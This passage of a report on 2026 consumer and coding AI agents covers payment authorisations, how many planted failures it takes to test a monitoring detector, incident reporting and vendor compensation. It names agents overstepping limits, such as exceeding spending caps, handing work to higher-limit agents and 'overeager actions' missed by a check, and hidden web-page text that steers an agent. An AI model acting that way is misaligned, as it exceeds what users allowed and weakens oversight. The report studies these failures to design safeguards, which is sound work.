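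Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) partly meets this condition. It records the limits the user approved and the information each participant received. According to Luitel, it does not settle who bears a loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

Now suppose the user does want to buy a medium shirt for less than $30, and that every shop follows the full design except where the table shows a difference.

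| Error | Does the authorisation stop it? |
|---|---|
| Agent chooses a $300 shirt | Yes |
| Someone changes the limit to $300 after the user approves it | Yes, because the signature no longer matches |
| Agent passes the job to another agent with a higher limit | Yes |
| Agent orders a small | Only if the limits include the size |
| Agent company's software leaves out the price limit, and the user approves without noticing | No, but the records would help in a dispute |
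| Hidden text on a web page steers the agent to a worse shirt for $29 | No |
| Shop takes the money and sends nothing | No |
| Agent uses a card saved at a shop that does not check authorisations | No |

An authorisation stops purchases that break a written limit, so it works best when the owner can write down nearly everything that matters. That is much easier for the printer's invoice, which has a known payee, amount and due date, than for choosing a good shirt.

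ChatGPT Wallet relies on the user's judgement at the moment of purchase. It gives the agent a payment token instead of the card details and requires a security check for every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and confirms with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026). An attentive user could catch the wrong size during this review. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, and written limits would then have to prevent the errors that users now catch themselves.

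Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate in July 2026. The bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, and would direct the standards agency NIST to find or develop ways of verifying what a user delegated. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the systems of different companies. NIST's draft plan starts with agents inside organisations and leaves consumer agents for later.

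### A pass mark for "reliable"

A tester can turn "reliable" into a pass mark by planting failures in an agent's work and counting how many the detector stops in time. If the detector's true miss rate is m and the failures are independent, it has a probability of (1 − m)ⁿ of catching all n of them. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the tester needs enough failures to make a perfect score unlikely for a detector that misses a share m:

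(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m)

By this calculation, showing a miss rate of no more than 1% would take 299 failures without a miss. The earlier worked example, in which a missed failure would cost $20,000, required a miss rate of no more than 0.45%. Showing that would take 665 failures without a miss.

A perfect score is a harsh standard for a test of this size. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would catch all 299 failures only about 22% of the time. A larger test can allow one miss in 473 failures, or two in 628, and still show a miss rate below 1%. The tester must fix the size in advance, or a vendor could keep adding cases until its product passed.

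The test must also include harmless actions, because a detector that flagged everything would catch every planted failure. If the detector being tested wrongly flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless actions, the tester could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was below about 1.5%.

Some existing tests are too small to show a miss rate below 1%. MobileGrail's collection has 210 unsafe runs, so even catching all of them would show only that a detector's miss rate was below about 1.4%. A tester also needs about 300 cases of each kind of failure that matters. Otherwise a detector could score well by catching many forged invoices in a test that included only a few unwanted deletions.

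*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains why nobody has agreed on such a test. A request can have several acceptable results, and these may vary by user. There is also no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, so each project sets its own. In open-source agent projects, only 7% to 8% of tests cover matters such as security, privacy and performance.

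### Why planted failures may mislead

The calculation assumes that planted failures resemble real ones. But testers can plant only failures they have thought of, and they tend to choose cases with a clear right answer. Dubey's behavioural monitors, for example, missed most of the invented counts that nobody had planted. Attackers also look for failures that the test didn't cover.

Even if the test includes every kind of failure, it may have them in the wrong proportions. Suppose a detector catches every forged invoice but misses 20% of misread account numbers. If misread numbers make up 2% of the planted failures and 40% of the real ones, it misses 0.4% of failures in the test and 8% in use. A test with 299 failures would contain about six misread numbers, and the detector would have about a one-in-four chance of catching all six and passing.

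Auditors could look for missed failures in real accounts, but such failures would probably be very rare. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and the detector misses 1% of those, one action in 100,000 is a missed failure. Auditors would have to check about 300,000 actions without finding one to show with 95% confidence that missed failures are rarer than that. It would be easier to collect failures that come to light in other ways, such as complaints and reversed payments, and check how many the detector had flagged, but this would leave out failures that nobody notices.

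### Outside testing, incident reports and compensation

A vendor that tests its own detector has a reason to plant failures that are easy to catch. An independent tester could choose the failures in secret and publish the results. OpenAI's plan to have four outside organisations evaluate its safeguards is a step toward independent testing, but customers would need to know what share of failures the detector misses in the product they use.

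Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has started to watch consumer agents. Meta has committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse, according to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). KBY Technologies' *ICO Says OpenAI Agreed to Voluntary Monitoring of Dots* describes a similar agreement of 2 December for Dots. The ICO discussed Meta's legal duties with the company before the launch, but under the scheme it scrutinises a product that people are already using. The ICO also deals mainly with personal data, so it might not notice if an agent paid the wrong supplier.

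*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests aviation-style incident databases, which would let vendors learn from one another's failures and give testers real cases to plant in tests. Reports would have to include the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. Even then, a public ranking would reward the vendors that make the least effort to find failures.

Compensating users for losses would give vendors a financial reason to improve detection. In the earlier worked example, an agent with a 90% detector caused an average of 0.1 missed failures a month. At $200 each, full compensation would cost $20 per user per month, the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. A vendor that reduced the miss rate from 10% to 1% would cut this to $2. Insurance could spread the cost, although a fault that affected many accounts at once could leave an insurer unable to pay. Users might take less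 care if they expected a refund.

Current products offer much less. Existing card protections still apply to eligible disputes in ChatGPT Wallet, but they do not commit OpenAI to covering its agent's mistakes. Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does.

### Dots, Muse and coding agents in December 2026

The table compares the main conditions with public evidence about the products. "Partly" means that a product has a safeguard that covers only part of the condition. "Not shown" means that public evidence doesn't show whether the product meets the condition. The entries for coding agents refer to Codex and Claude Code unless they name another product.

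| Condition | Proponent | How to measure it | Main objection | Dots | Muse | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No full autonomy | Mitchell and colleagues | List the serious actions that an agent can take without a person | Rules out some safe uses | Partly: approval for each Wallet purchase | Partly: asks about sensitive actions, but users can give standing permission | Partly: Claude Code asks by default, but users can turn this off |
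| Layered detection scaled to stakes | Partnership on AI | Miss and false-alarm rates for each kind of action | Cost and needless interruptions | Partly: separate check before actions | Partly: threat filters and Sentinel | Partly: automated review of some actions |
| Miss rate below 1% | Follows from the worked example | 299 planted failures without a miss, plus harmless actions | Planted failures may not resemble real ones | Not shown | Not shown | No for Claude Code's automatic check, which missed 17% of overeager actions; not shown for Codex |
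| Shared record format | Srikumar and Nguyen | Whether an outside monitor can reconstruct a task | Privacy and storage costs | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Staged access | OpenAI, in its business settings | Whether the agent must pass a test before each new permission | Owners may grant everything at once | Partly: read-only tools for unsolicited research | Partly: separate choices for reading and sending email | Partly: extra review outside the sandbox |
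| Regular readiness checks | Levy and Berger | Share of deliberately introduced faults that the checks find | Cost; the checker can also fail | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Least privilege | Altman; cybersecurity agencies | Permissions the agent holds but does not need | Makes the agent less useful | Partly: limits on websites, but a saved password opens a whole account | Partly: read-only email is available | Partly: Codex has a sandbox, but agents can use credentials left in their environment |
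| No mix of private data, untrusted content and outside communication | Willison; *Agentic Email* | Whether one agent has all three | Rules out most full email agents | No, with a mailbox and open browsing | No, with a mailbox and open browsing | Depends on files and internet access |
| Caps, delays and protected backups | Follows from the case for limiting losses | Largest loss before someone can intervene | Slower work; does not prevent leaks | Not shown | Not shown | Depends on the customer's setup; Replit separated test and live databases |
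| Signed payment authorisation | Google; Luitel | Share of test purchases outside the limits that shops refuse | Allows bad purchases within the limits | Partly: payment token and approval, but no shown use of AP2 | Partly: single-use card number, but no shown use of AP2 | Not shown; rarely relevant |
| Independent testing | OpenAI, in its outside assessments | Published results from a tester who chooses the failures | No agreed standard | Partly: outside attack tests of the underlying model | Not shown | Not shown |
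| Incident reporting | *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Failures per task, and time taken to report them | Penalises vendors that look hardest | Partly: voluntary UK scheme | Partly: voluntary UK scheme | Not shown |
| Compensation by the vendor | Follows from the economic case for making whoever causes harm pay | Share of users' losses that the vendor repays | Users may take less care | Not shown; card protections still apply | No: terms hold users responsible | Not shown |
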